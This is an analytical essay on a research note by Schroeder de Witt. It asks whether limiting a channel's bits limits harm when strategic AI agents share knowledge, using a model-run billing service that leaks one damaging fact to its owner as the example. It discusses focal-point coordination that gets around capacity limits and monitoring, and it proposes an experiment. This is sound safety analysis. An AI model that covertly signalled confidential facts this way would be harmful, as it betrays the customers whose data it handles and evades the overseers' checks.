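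Suppose a customer's records contain a million bits, and a service can leak one bit to its owner through the customer's bill. If the service leaked one of the million at random, the owner would probably learn nothing useful. But a strategic service can look for the yes-or-no fact that would hurt the customer most, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan. If that fact also stands out to the owner, it acts as a focal point, and the service can use the whole bit for the answer without having to say which question it is answering.

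The 2^k limit still holds in this case, but it no longer shows that the harm will be small.

Earlier researchers had noticed that the number of bits leaked can be a poor guide to the harm done. Proctor and Neumann warned that leaking one crucial yes-or-no answer could be enough to compromise a system. Moskowitz and Kang warned that a channel's capacity is not a sufficient measure of security when the message is short but very sensitive. Schroeder de Witt cites neither paper, though he acknowledges other work that measures leaks by their value to an attacker.

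In Lampson's classical problem, the service's owner could have written the program to report the most damaging fact, and would then know how to read that fact from the bill. Schroeder de Witt adds that nobody has to plan the leak, because two agents might settle on the same fact through shared knowledge alone.

### A small signal that selects a joint plan

Schroeder de Witt connects his argument to correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan is chosen at random and each player learns only their own part. No player gains by departing from their part while the others follow theirs.

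Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the battle of the sexes game as an example. Ann and Bob each choose between a concert and a football match. If both choose the concert, Ann scores 2 and Bob 1. If both choose the match, the scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither scores. If they toss a coin that both see, then go to the concert on heads and the match on tails, they always meet and average 1.5 points each. Neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it. Without a shared signal, the only equilibrium in which they average the same score gives each two thirds of a point.

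The players can coordinate even if they see different signals. In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, Forges and Ray (2024) describe a game from Aumann's 1974 paper in which a device picks A, B or C at random. One player learns only whether it picked A, and the other only whether it picked C. With these yes-or-no signals, each player can average 5 points, compared with about 4.67 in the best ordinary equilibrium.

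One bit is enough to choose between two plans, however elaborate they are. Suppose the owner is ready to demand immediate payment from customers who are about to default and to leave the others alone. One bit in the bill determines which plan the owner follows, and the harm depends on what that plan does to the customer.

Unlike Aumann's coin, the bill depends on confidential data. The equilibrium also requires both players to know what heads and tails mean. Forges and Ray report that most people in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, but the service and the owner have no mediator to explain the signal.

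### When a limit on bits does limit harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm if any of three conditions holds. The table applies these conditions to the bill.

| Condition | A bill that meets it | A bill that may not |
|---|---|---|
| The sender is not strategic | A simple program multiplies hours worked by a published rate | A language model reads the records and sets the price |
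| The two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact | The owner can't tell what kind of data the service handled | Both sides know the customer's business and run on the same model |
| The channel's capacity is below the information in the most harmful fact | Every customer pays the same fee | The service can choose between two plausible amounts |

A simple billing program is safe only if the customer can trust or check its code, because its author could have written it to leak information. Shared knowledge is also hard to rule out, because models' training text overlaps and a service's owner usually knows what it is for.

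Whether limiting capacity is enough depends on how much information a leak must reveal to do harm. If a leak is damaging only when it reveals most of a list of 5,000 clients, ten bits can do little harm. But a single yes-or-no fact takes at most one bit to reveal, and less on average if one answer is much more likely. For example, revealing whether a customer has a diagnosis that applies to one customer in 100 takes about 0.08 bits on average.

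Keeping capacity below the information in the fact doesn't prevent all harm either. A signal that carries only 0.28 bits about an evenly balanced fact can still raise the owner's chance of guessing it from 50 to 80 percent. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets the stricter requirement that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which in practice means removing the channel if the sender is strategic.

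He concludes that designers may need to limit the harm directly, regardless of what leaks. For instance, if the owner had to offer every customer the same terms, it couldn't use the leaked fact to give one of them a worse deal.

### Whether this is only compression

Schroeder de Witt is concerned that agents can choose what to send according to the damage it will do. One could object that the argument only describes compression, since agents with shared knowledge have a codebook in common, and a good codebook lets them say more with fewer bits. He accepts this description but thinks it doesn't address his concern, because the classical theory already allows for any code.

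His reply explains why a bit count is a poor measure of harm, but the customer may have more options than he suggests. If a fact stands out enough for two agents to choose it without talking, she or her own model may identify it too. She could then leave it out of the records, or vary it in a test and check whether the owner's behaviour changes. Schroeder de Witt argues that outsiders generally can't predict the conventions agents learn. That is plausible for an arbitrary code but less plausible for the choice of fact, because his argument requires the fact to be common knowledge.

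The same point weakens his answer to another objection, that more capable models would help overseers as well as the agents they oversee. He replies that overseers would mainly get better at monitoring, probing and reducing capacity, which do not necessarily limit harm. But a more capable model could also help the customer predict which fact would do the most damage and withhold it.

### Whether the agents would agree

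Schroeder de Witt's note contains no experiment. He assumes that the service and the owner agree without help on which fact the bill concerns and which amount means "yes".

Suppose they choose the same fact with probability a and, when they do, read the signal the same way with probability b. If the possible facts are independent and evenly balanced, the owner is right about the fact it has in mind with probability

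ab + (1 − a)/2 = 1/2 + a(b − 1/2)

If they always agree on both the fact and the reading, the owner is always right. If they always choose the same fact but agree on the reading only half the time, the owner does no better than without a bill. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.82, as in the earlier example of two copies reading a light, the owner is right about 76 percent of the time. The service could instead name the fact in its message, but identifying one of 1,000 facts would take about 10 bits.

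Schroeder de Witt calls the assumption that models share a sense of what stands out "empirically plausible" and cites three studies as evidence. None of the studies tested whether models would choose the same damaging fact from confidential data. Aharon and colleagues found that models often match choices without talking, but the choices were between things like prizes and places. They also warn that coordination may fail if different models find different things salient. The groups in Ashery and colleagues' naming games had repeated meetings with feedback to help them agree.

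The third study, *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-4-era models on four cooperative games, with mixed results. In a cooking game, where the best move depends mostly on what a player can see, GPT-4-turbo had the best score in three of five kitchens, ahead of networks trained for the game. The models struggled in Hanabi, where players have to consider what their partner believes and intends. On multiple-choice questions about the best move for the team, some models did worse than random guessing. Agashe and colleagues also gave the models a description of each game that included its conventions, which the service and the owner would have to work out for themselves.

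The evidence that models would read the signal the same way is weaker. In Cat and Dog, models often failed to agree on what a single light meant. Schroeder de Witt himself notes preliminary findings that whether agents can settle on compatible schemes seems to depend on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge.

Repeated bills would make it easier for the service and the owner to agree on a code. If the service always uses the same amount for customers likely to default, and the owner later learns who defaulted, the owner can work out the code. The argument is therefore more plausible when the two deal with each other regularly than when they meet only once.

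An experiment could measure whether two models agree on which fact a bit is about and which value means yes. The sender would see an invented record with 20 yes-or-no facts and send one bit. The receiver would then say which fact the bit was about and whether the answer was yes. As a control, the experimenter would replace the sender's bit with a random one in some rounds.
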